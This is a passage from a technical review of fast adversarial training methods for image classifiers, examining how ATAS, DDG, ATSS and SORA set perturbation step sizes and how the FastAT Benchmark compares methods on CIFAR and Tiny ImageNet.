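
v_new = β · v_old + (1 − β) · ‖g‖²
α = γ / (c + √v_new)
δ_new = clip( δ_old + α · sign(g) ).

Here v is a running average of the squared gradient norm, and β = 0.5 controls the weight given to past values. The constant c keeps the step from growing without limit when the gradient is tiny. Huang and colleagues set the maximum step size, γ/c, to 16/255 and used c = 0.01 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.1 for ImageNet.

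The following example uses the CIFAR settings and two invented images, with steps in levels of 1/255.

| Quantity | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Old v | 0.004² = 0.000016 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| New gradient norm | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| New v | 0.000026 | 0.001 |
| √v | 0.0051 | 0.0316 |
| Step α | 10.6 | 3.8 |

Suppose a pixel in each of two images has a stored perturbation of +5 and a negative gradient entry. One step moves it to −5.6 in image A but only to +1.2 in image B. If the gradient entry stays negative, image B's pixel reaches −8 within three more epochs at the same step size. ATAS keeps the old perturbation for this reason, since a short step from a fresh random start would leave many pixels far from the ±8 limit in every epoch.

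The new step size needs no extra passes because the attack already computes the gradient. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrank each stored perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it again before use. This cuts storage from the 771 GB calculated earlier to about 16 GB.

### Does adapting the step explain the results?

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results, with clean accuracy first in each cell and accuracy under AutoAttack second, both in per cent. They trained the CIFAR networks for 30 epochs and the ImageNet networks for 90, and lacked the computing power for PGD-10 training on ImageNet.

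| Dataset, network and budget | RS-FGSM | ATTA | ATAS | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 83.99 / 42.95 | 82.16 / 42.51 | 81.22 / 45.38 | 80.13 / 45.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | 67.75 / 0.00 | 63.37 / 17.02 | 64.11 / 21.09 | 61.08 / 23.34 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 80.21 / 0.00 | 85.90 / 46.84 | 85.96 / 48.72 | 85.00 / 51.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 59.35 / 19.73 | 57.21 / 21.03 | 55.49 / 22.62 | 54.08 / 23.04 |
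| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 2/255 | 67.83 / 43.58 | 66.62 / 45.00 | 69.10 / 46.01 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 66.75 / 0.00 | 63.28 / 29.46 | 65.26 / 30.07 | – |

ATAS did not collapse in any of these settings. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, it took about a quarter of PGD-10's training time and came within 0.6 points of it on both CIFAR datasets. Its lead over ATTA ranged from 0.6 points on ImageNet at 4/255 to 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

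Huang and colleagues treat the comparison with ATTA as a test of the adaptive step, since the two methods otherwise work alike. But they ran ATTA with a fixed step of 4/255, while ATAS's step averaged 9.3/255 in a run where they report the average, so the longer step could account for part of the gain. In another comparison, ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255, while ATAS stayed stable despite its longer average step. A fixed step between 4/255 and 8/255 might have closed some of the gap without a collapse.

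A version that kept RS-FGSM's random start provides better evidence for the adaptive step itself. On WideResNet-28-10, it avoided the collapse with an average step of 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 it was compared with. How the adaptive rule varies the step between images must therefore matter, since it cannot have worked by shortening the steps overall.

How much the step sizes differ seems to matter less. Raising c makes them more alike. Going from c = 0.01 to c = 0.04 reduces the ratio between the steps for images A and B from 2.8 to 1.6. When Huang and colleagues made the same change with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 45.4% at 8/255 and fell by 0.6 points at 16/255.

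### What the convergence theorem covers

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that ATAS converges faster than ATTA. They bound the regret, a measure of how far training remains from the solution of the min-max problem, summed over T updates. Let Gᵢ be the largest gradient norm that image i can have, d the number of pixel values and D = 2ε the width of the budget. For large T, the two bounds differ only in one term:

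Fixed step: D · √(dT) · √(mean of Gᵢ²)
Adaptive step: D · √(dT) · (mean of Gᵢ) / (1 − β)^(1/4).

The root mean square is never smaller than the mean, and it is much larger when a few images have very large gradients, which favours the adaptive step. The factor (1 − β)^(1/4) reduces this advantage, but Huang and colleagues print the ratio with this factor inverted, so it appears to increase the advantage.

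With β = 0.5, the correct factor is 0.84. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the measured mean of Gᵢ² was about 1.4 times the square of the mean of Gᵢ. This makes the fixed-step term 0.84 × √1.4, or about 0.99 times the adaptive one, so the theorem predicts practically no advantage for adaptive steps. At 16/255, the measured ratio was 1.6, which makes the fixed-step term about 6% larger than the adaptive one. With β = 0, which removes the running average, the adaptive bound would never be worse than the fixed-step bound.

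The theorem also requires a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the image, and neither holds for a deep network. It applies to a variant of ATAS that moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry instead of by its sign, and whose running average can never decrease. In practice, ATAS did reach a lower training loss than ATTA, whose loss under PGD-10 was 3% higher at 8/255 and 13% higher at 16/255. But the theorem does not explain why ATAS avoids the collapse, since its assumptions rule out the kind of distorted loss surface that a collapse produces.

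### Setting the budget by confidence

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also vary the perturbation by image, but base it on the network's confidence in the correct class. They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by confidence, divided it into four groups, and raised the budget of one group to 16/255 while leaving the others at 8/255. Training was stable when the high-confidence group received the larger perturbations, but prone to collapse when the low-confidence group did.

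When each batch was split into 32 groups of four images, giving a single low-confidence group a budget of 12/255 could still cause a collapse, so about 3% of a batch can be enough to destabilize training. This is more direct evidence than the ATAS experiments provide, because the network trained on all the images and only one group's perturbations changed.

Lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 0.41. The gains are small, but they show that using shorter perturbations need not reduce robustness if the images are chosen well. The network misclassifies most of the images in this group anyway, so a stronger attack on them may mainly reinforce the error.

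Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), gives each image its own budget, in units of 1/255:

εᵢ = 8 + 2 · [ tanh(rᵢ − 8) − tanh(120 − rᵢ) ].

The rank rᵢ must run from 1 for the least confident image to 128 for the most confident. The paper describes the opposite order, which would give the hardest images the largest budgets and contradict its findings. Since tanh switches from −1 to 1 over only a few ranks, the formula produces almost exactly three levels. Roughly the eight least confident images get a budget of 4, the eight most confident get 12, and the rest keep 8.

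DDG starts from an earlier perturbation, takes a step of at least 8/255 and clips the result to the image's own budget. It also changes the training labels and adds a penalty to the loss. Removing the individual budgets lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 82.67% to 81.70% and PGD-10 accuracy from 60.44% to 59.54%, but training did not collapse. In this setup, the individual budgets therefore improved accuracy modestly but were not needed to keep training stable.

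The full method's advantage also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it scored 59.33% under PGD-50, 3.9 points above TDAT, the earlier fast method it builds on. Under AutoAttack the two scored nearly the same, at 48.08% and 48.06%, and FGSM-PGK scored higher than both, at 48.94%.

### Matching the step to the noise

ATSS, a 2025 method by Zhao, Ding and colleagues, sets the step size by comparing the gradient's direction with the random noise that the attack started from, rather than by using the gradient's size or the network's confidence. It takes a longer step when the noise points against the gradient, because the two partly cancel and weaken the attack, and a shorter step when they point the same way, to keep the total perturbation from growing too large. The step is inversely proportional to a similarity measure that combines the cosine between the two directions with the Euclidean distance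 between them.

ATSS is meant as a compromise between RS-FGSM and N-FGSM. Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute N-FGSM's lower clean accuracy to its large perturbations. De Jorge and colleagues' ablations only partly support this, since wider noise lowered clean accuracy much less than a longer gradient step did.

As with N-FGSM, though, noise that is independent of the gradient signs nearly averages out over a whole image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the noise and the gradient signs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.018, and the Euclidean distance between them varies by less than 1%. The similarity between noise and signs is therefore nearly the same for almost all images, so their step sizes can differ substantially only if the step rule magnifies these small differences.

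The cosine similarity could become more informative when the loss is curved, because the gradient at the noisy image then depends on the noise and the similarity can move away from zero. ATSS would then respond partly to curvature.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues tested ATSS with ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They report that it avoided catastrophic overfitting and had higher clean and robust accuracy than other fast methods, with almost no additional training time. One could test whether the similarity itself contributes by computing the steps as usual and then shuffling them among the images in each batch. If the results stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from the overall range of step lengths.

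## Can the step size be set from the measured curvature of the loss?

Ideally, a single gradient step would end near the point where the loss stops rising. ATAS, the method of Huang and colleagues, sets the step size from the length of the gradient, which measures how steep the loss is at the start but not how far it keeps rising. SSAT tests several points along the step, which takes extra forward passes. SORA (short for second-order adaptive), which Teymourian and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2026, uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the loss keeps rising, without extra passes through the network.

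### Finding the peak from two slopes

Let g be the loss gradient at the attack's starting point, p the vector of its signs, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss is quadratic along p, a step of size α gives

L(x + αp) = L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) · pᵀHp.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which equals gᵀp. The slope along the step is ‖g‖₁ + α · pᵀHp. When pᵀHp is negative, the slope falls steadily and the loss peaks where it reaches zero:

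α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp.

Computing H directly is impractical because it has more than 9 million entries for a single CIFAR-10 image. Earlier work avoided computing it in other ways. For example, in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) used second-order information to build stronger training attacks, though not for single-step training.

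SORA needs only the single number pᵀHp, and a second gradient is enough to find it. In the quadratic model, the gradient at the attacked point is g′ = g + αHp, so pᵀHp = (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Substituting this into the formula for the peak gives

α* = α / (1 − r), with r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁.

The ratio r compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the start. Suppose the step was 8/255 long. If the slope has halved, r is 0.5 and the loss peaks at 16/255. If the slope has reached zero, r is 0 and the step ended at the peak. If the loss is falling as fast at the end as it was rising at the start, r is −1 and the peak was at 4/255. If the loss is linear, r is 1 and there is no peak. If r is above 1, the loss curves upwards. In both the last two cases, SORA uses the longest step it allows.

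When the gradient changes length but not direction, r changes and PertAlign (the warning signal described earlier) does not, so r is more useful for choosing a step length. If all gradients grow by the same factor, r stays the same, whereas the step in ATAS would shrink.

As with PertAlign, the second gradient, g′, takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights only has to continue one layer further, to the pixels. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes per batch, the same as for FGSM. But g′ is available only after the network has processed the finished attack. Building a better attack on the same images would take a third pass, as in PGD-2, so SORA applies the result to later batches.

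### The algorithm and its settings

For every batch, SORA does the following:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the images and compute the gradient g there.
2. For each pixel and colour channel, draw a separate step size between 0 and α*, and move the value by that amount along the sign of its gradient entry.
3. Keep the pixel values in their valid range, but do not clip the perturbation back into the budget.
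4. Update the weights on the resulting images, and keep g′ from the same backward pass.
5. Add the new r to a running average: v_new = (1 − β) · v_old + β · r.
6. Set the upper limit for the next batch to α* = α₀ / (1 − v), or to α_max if that is smaller or if v is at least 1.

Teymourian and colleagues use α₀ = 0.02, β = 0.05 and α_max = 2ε for every dataset and network. Pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, so α₀ is 5.1/255. At ε = 8/255, v = 0.5 gives α* = 0.04, or about 10/255, and α* reaches the cap α_max = 16/255 when v is about 0.68. Each step is drawn uniformly between 0 and α*, so the average step at the cap is 8/255, equal to ε. The running average starts at 0.99, so training begins at the cap.

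The derivation assumes that every pixel moves by the same α, which is not true when the steps are drawn separately for each pixel. It still holds on average if α is the mean step, because the random deviations largely cancel over thousands of pixel values.

### What the fixed numerator changes

The formula derived from the quadratic model has the current step α in its numerator, but the algorithm replaces it with the constant α₀. Teymourian and colleagues make this substitution for stability and say that the proof remains valid if α₀ is small enough. However, the substitution changes the computed step size, even on a perfectly quadratic loss.

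Let P be the true distance to the peak and s the average step. Then r = 1 − s/P, and the original formula returns P whatever the value of s. With the fixed numerator, the result is α₀P/s. Because s is half of α*, the two settle at

α* = √(2α₀P).

The table shows what this means at ε = 8/255, with all distances in levels of 1/255.

| Distance to the peak | Upper limit α* | Average step |
|---|---|---|
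| 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 25 or more | 16 (cap) | 8 |

SORA thus shortens its steps as the peak gets closer, but by much less than in proportion to the distance, and the average step usually stops well before the peak. α* is therefore better described as a cautious adjustment than as the optimal step.

The running average also stabilizes the step size. Without it, a step that was too long would make the next one too short by the same factor, and the one after that too long again. With β = 0.05, the step size approaches its final value smoothly.

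The fixed numerator may also help where the quadratic model fails. In the collapsed networks that Teymourian and colleagues plotted, the loss along the attack direction has a bump close to the image and then flattens out. If the slope at the end of an 8-level step is near zero, r is near 0 and the original formula places the peak at 8 levels. But accuracy in such a network dropped most sharply at about 2 levels. SORA's formula gives α* = 5.1 in this case, so the average step is about 2.6 levels, much closer to where accuracy dropped.

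### Using one batch's curvature for another batch

SORA assumes that the weights change little between updates and that batches resemble each other, since they come from the same training data. The running average also smooths out differences between batches, but it responds fairly quickly when curvature rises everywhere. If r suddenly falls from 0.9 to 0 and stays there, v drops below 0.68 after 6 batches, and the limit falls to about 10/255 after 12. The printed algorithm delays the response by one more batch because it computes α* before including the newest r. The response is still quick compared with the 75 batches the collapse took in Pan's run.

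A change that affects only a few images is harder to catch. If 3% of a batch had r = −1 and the rest had r = 0.9, the equally weighted average would be 0.84, and every image would still get the maximum step. Teymourian and colleagues defend the shared limit by describing collapse as universal, affecting all images rather than isolated outliers. This description fits the finished collapse, but collapse may begin more locally. Huang and colleagues saw the loss distort first around images with large gradients, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues could provoke a collapse by enlarging the perturbations of about 3% of each batch.

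If a program computes r by summing the gradient entries over the whole batch before dividing, images with large gradients would count for more. This would make SORA somewhat sensitive to the images most likely to cause catastrophic overfitting. A per-image version would need to store a value for each image between epochs, as ATAS does, so the stored curvature would be one epoch old.

### On CIFAR-10, the step hardly adapts

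Apart from a few early batches, SORA stayed at its cap throughout training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. There it is in effect a method with a fixed range of step sizes, and a close relative of N-FGSM. A uniform draw between 0 and 2ε is the same as a full step of ε plus uniform noise between −ε and ε. The perturbation at the cap is therefore

δ = η + ξ + ε · sign(∇L(x + η)),

where η is the random start and ξ is a second, independent dose of noise of the same width, which SORA adds after computing the gradient. N-FGSM instead adds all its noise beforehand. Both methods can move a pixel by up to 24 levels, and both leave about half of the pixels outside the budget if the gradient signs don't depend on the noise. SORA's average squared perturbation is 5ε²/3, compared with 7ε²/3 for N-FGSM.

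The sensitivity tests confirm that the curvature rule has little effect here. Teymourian and colleagues varied α₀ between 0.01 and 0.05 and β between 0.02 and 0.10. At the default cap, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 48.22% and 48.85%. Only the cap made a clear difference, and it acted like a fixed step size. The next table compares their results (α₀ = 0.02, β = 0.05) with those of de Jorge and colleagues for N-FGSM with k = 2ε. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10 for SORA and under the slightly stronger PGD-50-10 for N-FGSM.

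| Average step | SORA | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75ε (SORA cap 1.5ε) | 83.97 / 45.70 | 84.49 / 44.44 |
| ε (cap 2ε) | 79.84 / 48.70 | 80.58 / 48.12 |
| 1.25ε (cap 2.5ε) | 75.87 / 49.36 | 76.49 / 49.77 |

The two columns nearly match, although the training runs and tests were not identical. SORA follows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where α₀ and β make almost no difference and a higher cap raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. SORA's good results on these two datasets are therefore not evidence that measuring curvature helps.

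The same caution applies to a test of batch sizes from 32 to 512, in which SORA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 46.38% to 48.64%. Batch size affects how noisy r is and how many updates there are per epoch, but neither matters much while the rule's output is at its cap.

The rule shortens the step below the cap more readily at larger perturbation budgets, because α₀ stays fixed while the cap grows with ε. At 16/255, SORA shortens the step whenever v falls below 0.84. It trained without collapsing at this budget and reached 67.66% clean accuracy and 27.12% under PGD-10. On TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, the budget is 3/255 and the cap is 6/255, so the step shortens only when v is below 0.15. The TissueMNIST results may therefore be a poor test of the adaptive part.

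### Which part does the work on PathMNIST?

On PathMNIST, the tissue images on which N-FGSM's default settings failed, SORA kept adjusting its step throughout training. It also did so on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to find out what each component contributes. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 and changed one component at a time:

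| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random sampling of steps | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With clamping | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the computed step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

The computed step size matters most, since removing it lowers accuracy under PGD-10 by 28 points. Teymourian and colleagues also read the table as evidence that variable step sizes improve robustness, in line with their account of epsilon overfitting. The row without random sampling doesn't support this, because its difference of 0.21 points is far smaller than the variation between runs. The 45.56% comes from a single run, while SORA averaged 43.56% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.66 points.

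This small effect makes sense because separate draws for the 2,352 pixel values of a PathMNIST image nearly average out, as N-FGSM's noise does. At the cap, an image's mean step size has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 levels around 8. Drawing one random step size per image would vary the distance moved along the attack direction more and be a better test of epsilon overfitting.

The clamping row is harder to interpret. Clamping could mean clipping the whole perturbation into the budget, which cuts the average effective step at the cap from ε to two-thirds of ε, or limiting each individual step to ε, which cuts it to three-quarters of ε. A shorter step alone does not seem to explain the loss of 11 points, because lowering the cap to 1.5ε also reduces the average at the cap to three-quarters of ε, and robust accuracy was still 43.59%. Clipping the whole perturbation would also set about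 half the pixels to exactly +ε or −ε at the cap, which makes the perturbations more alike.

PGD-10 accuracy overstates robustness on this dataset. Full SORA averaged 35.54% under AutoAttack, 8 points below its PGD-10 figure. N-FGSM scored 18.84% under PGD-10 but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. SORA without the computed step scored 17.23% under PGD-10, so it could also have almost no real robustness.

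The table below shows a sweep over the settings. Each cell lists PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST, in per cent, for β = 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, in that order.

| α₀ | Cap 1.5ε | Cap 2ε | Cap 2.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.21 / 42.98 / 44.22 | 42.98 / 44.01 / 41.87 | 44.65 / 44.00 / 37.72 |
| 0.02 | 45.06 / 43.59 / 43.04 | 35.84 / 45.56 / 44.47 | 39.04 / 44.50 / 43.48 |
| 0.05 | 40.38 / 46.85 / 45.22 | 23.72 / 19.90 / 21.78 | 36.49 / 25.57 / 45.35 |

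With α₀ = 0.05 and a cap of 2ε, the step shortens only when v falls below about 0.2, which rarely happens. Robust accuracy is 20% to 24%, not far above the 17% that SORA reached without the computed step. Because the two results are similar, the large drop in the ablation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lower-left cell is more surprising. At a cap of 1.5ε, α₀ = 0.05 already exceeds the cap, so SORA shortens the step only if the average slope at the end of the step has turned negative. Training then uses a nearly fixed range of steps averaging three-quarters of ε, yet it reached between 40% and 47%. A fixed, shorter step may therefore be nearly enough on PathMNIST, although the rule could still have intervened at a critical moment. A run at this cap with the rule switched off would settle the question.

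If a fixed step is enough, SORA's advantage is that it doesn't need a separate search for the right step on each dataset, which matters because its purpose is to save computation. It takes long steps on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on PathMNIST. The lower cap would have reduced robust accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10, where the default cap works well.

The rule's own settings also affect robust accuracy on PathMNIST, though. At the default α₀ and cap, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.02 lowered it by almost 10 points, plausibly because the rule responds more slowly. With β = 0.02, it would take 14 batches instead of 6 to shorten the step after the sudden change in curvature considered above. These are single runs, so some of the differences must be noise.

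Teymourian and colleagues also used PathMNIST to choose α₀ and β, because the step stayed close to its cap on the CIFAR datasets. The PathMNIST results are therefore not an independent test of the default settings. ImageNet-100 is a better test, because SORA adjusted its step there without being tuned on that dataset. It reached 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack in a single run.

### The version for Euclidean distance

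The derivation works for any attack direction. Teymourian and colleagues also adapted it to an ℓ2 budget, which limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. The steepest direction is then the gradient itself, so g takes the place of its signs p. The ratio becomes

r = gᵀg′ / ‖g‖² = (‖g′‖ / ‖g‖) · PertAlign,

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's Euclidean length. PertAlign measures how far the gradient has turned, and the first factor corrects for how much it has grown or shrunk. The random start is Gaussian noise rescaled to the length of the budget, and the rest of the algorithm stays much the same. The step has to be measured along a gradient of unit length if its cap is to be comparable with the budget, but this rescaling does not change r.

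After 30 epochs of training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), PreAct ResNet-18 reached 81.94% clean accuracy and 53.72% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, and 56.75% and 30.19% on CIFAR-100. Two other 18-layer networks scored within a percentage point of these values. A budget of 0.5 is equivalent to changing each pixel by about 2.3 levels out of 255 if the perturbation is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, so these runs may have been at little risk of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues published no fixed-step comparison for the ℓ2 version, so it is unclear whether the adaptive rule helps there.

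## How do the fixes compare under the same training conditions?

Most of the papers described so far used their own training schedules and stopping rules, which can affect results more than the fix itself. N-FGSM with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 47.77% under AutoAttack in one 2026 comparison and 43.96% in another. That gap of nearly 4 points is larger than many of the differences between competing methods, so methods can be ranked fairly only if they were trained the same way.

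The higher score comes from *FastAT Benchmark*, in which Chao Pan and Xin Yao compared more than twenty fast methods on three sets of ordinary photographs in April 2026. The lower one comes from Teymourian and colleagues, who tested SORA against 15 other training methods on six datasets, two of them medical.

### One recipe for every method

Pan and Yao rewrote every method in a single code base and trained each one three times, with different random seeds, for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images. All runs used the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, crops and flips, and no extra training data. The network was ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

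Before training, they set aside 1,000 of the training images (2,000 on Tiny ImageNet). From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images and tested it on the test set.

The recipe also includes label smoothing and weight averaging. With a decay rate of 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last five epochs on CIFAR-10.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for eight methods. FGSM-PGI is the benchmark's name for Jia and colleagues' 2022 method, which starts from earlier perturbations and adds an output penalty. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the three runs.

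| Training method | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % | Time, seconds | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 ± 0.95 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66 ± 4.65 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 ± 2.34 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.85 ± 3.07 | 45.94 ± 2.19 | 1,924 | 1.39 |
| SSAT | 84.80 ± 2.24 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 2,121 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 ± 0.63 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 |
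| GradAlign | 79.39 ± 1.97 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 ± 0.32 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

N-FGSM comes within 2.7 points of PGD training and takes 28% as long. It is also level with GradAlign, because the 0.22-point difference between them is smaller than either method's spread. N-FGSM takes about a third as long as GradAlign. These results agree with those of de Jorge and colleagues in 2022, who used a different schedule.

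FGSM-PGI closes most of the remaining gap to PGD. It is 2.1 points more robust than N-FGSM, and its results vary less across three runs than those of any other method in the table. However, it takes 36% longer to train. Its regularization penalty probably accounts for much of the gain in robustness, as it did in Jia and colleagues' ablation.

The next table gives the AutoAttack results on the other two datasets, with time and memory for Tiny ImageNet.

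| Training method | CIFAR-100, % | Tiny ImageNet, % | Time, seconds | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| RS-FGSM | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| ZeroGrad | 25.00 ± 0.14 | 18.15 ± 1.11 | 8,219 | 4.56 |
| SSAT | 18.83 ± 0.73 | 11.94 ± 0.12 | 9,459 | 4.58 |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 11,200 | 18.57 |
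| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 28,573 | 4.56 |

PGD and FGSM-PGI hold the top two places on all three datasets. N-FGSM, ZeroGrad and GradAlign come next, in a different order each time. ZeroGrad does worse than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is as robust and 4 points more accurate on clean images (57.25% against 53.22%).

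SSAT has the highest clean accuracy in this group on every dataset, reaching 59.82% on Tiny ImageNet against 47.50% for N-FGSM, but it is far less robust. FGSM-PCO, which mixes old and new perturbations, shows the same pattern on the harder datasets. It looks like one of the better choices on CIFAR-10, where it scores 48.52% under AutoAttack, but on Tiny ImageNet it scores only 11.24%, with 59.67% clean accuracy.

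### Time and memory

The time measurements are only precise to a few per cent. For example, plain FGSM appears to take longer than RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10, although it requires slightly less computation. The larger differences are clear, and on Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign takes even longer than PGD.

PGD takes about 3.5 times as long as FGSM in this benchmark, a lower ratio than elsewhere. Counting forward-backward passes gives a ratio of 5.5 for ten-step PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports timings equivalent to about 5.4 times FGSM for PGD-10 and 3.3 times for GradAlign. Either Pan and Yao's PGD training uses fewer attack steps, or work that all methods share, such as loading and testing images, takes up much of the total time.

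FGSM-PGI's main drawback is its memory use. On CIFAR-10 it needs 1.15 GB more than N-FGSM, close to the 1.23 GB calculated earlier for storing a starting point and a running gradient sum for every image. On Tiny ImageNet it needs 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. This 14 GB difference is well above the 9.8 GB that the two stored arrays should take, so the implementation apparently keeps a third array on Tiny ImageNet. Moving the arrays out of graphics memory would reduce peak memory use but take time.

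Starting from patterns that many images share avoids most of this storage. FGSM-CUAP, one of the three methods of this kind in the benchmark, scores 49.55% on CIFAR-10, 25.85% on CIFAR-100 and 19.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Its robustness is less than half a point below FGSM-PGI's. On Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset, it needs only 4.60 GB, a quarter of the memory FGSM-PGI uses, but it trains about 8% more slowly than FGSM-PGI and nearly 50% more slowly than N-FGSM.

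RS-FGSM can also do much better with ConvergeSmooth, which modifies training as a whole to prevent abrupt changes. The combination, FGSM-RS-CS, scores 48.64% on CIFAR-10 and 26.20% on CIFAR-100, which is 0.9 and 1.3 points above N-FGSM, in about the same time. On Tiny ImageNet it is level with N-FGSM but takes 23% longer and needs 6.64 GB. In *Supplementary Material for "Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence"*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe versions for single images and whole batches, and say that other starting points combine easily with the technique.

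### Why plain FGSM scores 37%

FGSM scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, even though a collapsed FGSM model has almost no accuracy under that attack. This is probably because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, a form of early stopping that discards any checkpoints saved after a collapse. The FGSM model's clean accuracy of 69.17% fits this explanation, since Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM models had similarly low clean accuracy (71.14%).

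Weight averaging probably helps as well. In Pan's FGSM run, the averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse of the current weights. But if a collapse lasts much longer than the period the average covers, the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

Teymourian and colleagues' runs with the same network and dataset suggest how the final weights would perform. FGSM scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. RS-FGSM averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01, which fits one run at about 42% and two at zero. Its benchmark score of 43.09% is therefore weak evidence that it avoids catastrophic overfitting until the end of training.

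If two of the three RS-FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 had the same accuracy, the benchmark's reported average and spread put them at about 46% and the third at about 37%, about the same as plain FGSM. The third run may have collapsed early and left only an undertrained checkpoint. N-FGSM's accuracy varied little between runs, so such a collapse is unlikely there, at least before the stage of training that produced its best checkpoints.

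The rule's second weakness is that a collapsed model can still score well under PGD-10. On CIFAR-10, ELLE, which penalizes nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 50.74% under PGD-10 but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of its runs were again alike, selecting by PGD-10 kept a checkpoint in the third that scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 3% under AutoAttack.

SSAT has a milder version of the problem. On CIFAR-10 it scores 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack. That gap is 13 points, compared with about 5 for N-FGSM. SSAT would look nearly as robust as N-FGSM if both were tested only with PGD.

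The rule is still fair, because it applies to every method and anyone training a model for use would want the best checkpoint. But the benchmark measures how good a model each method can produce with regular PGD checks, not how reliably the method prevents collapse. Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 requires about 80 forward-backward passes, so checking after every epoch would also add about 10% to the computation for single-step training on CIFAR-10.

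### Two PGD rows, and other limits

Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, but they list PGD training both with and without averaging. Without it, PGD training scores 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 6.2 points lower than with it, and uses slightly less memory (1.30 GB against 1.39 GB). FGSM and N-FGSM also use 1.39 GB, so probably all the single-step methods used averaging and only the plain PGD run did not.

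N-FGSM is 3.4 points more robust than plain PGD on CIFAR-10 but 2.7 points less robust than averaged PGD. The claim that single-step methods can match or beat PGD is therefore much easier to support against the plain version. No single-step method beats averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET leads averaged PGD by 0.11 points, which is within the spread between runs.

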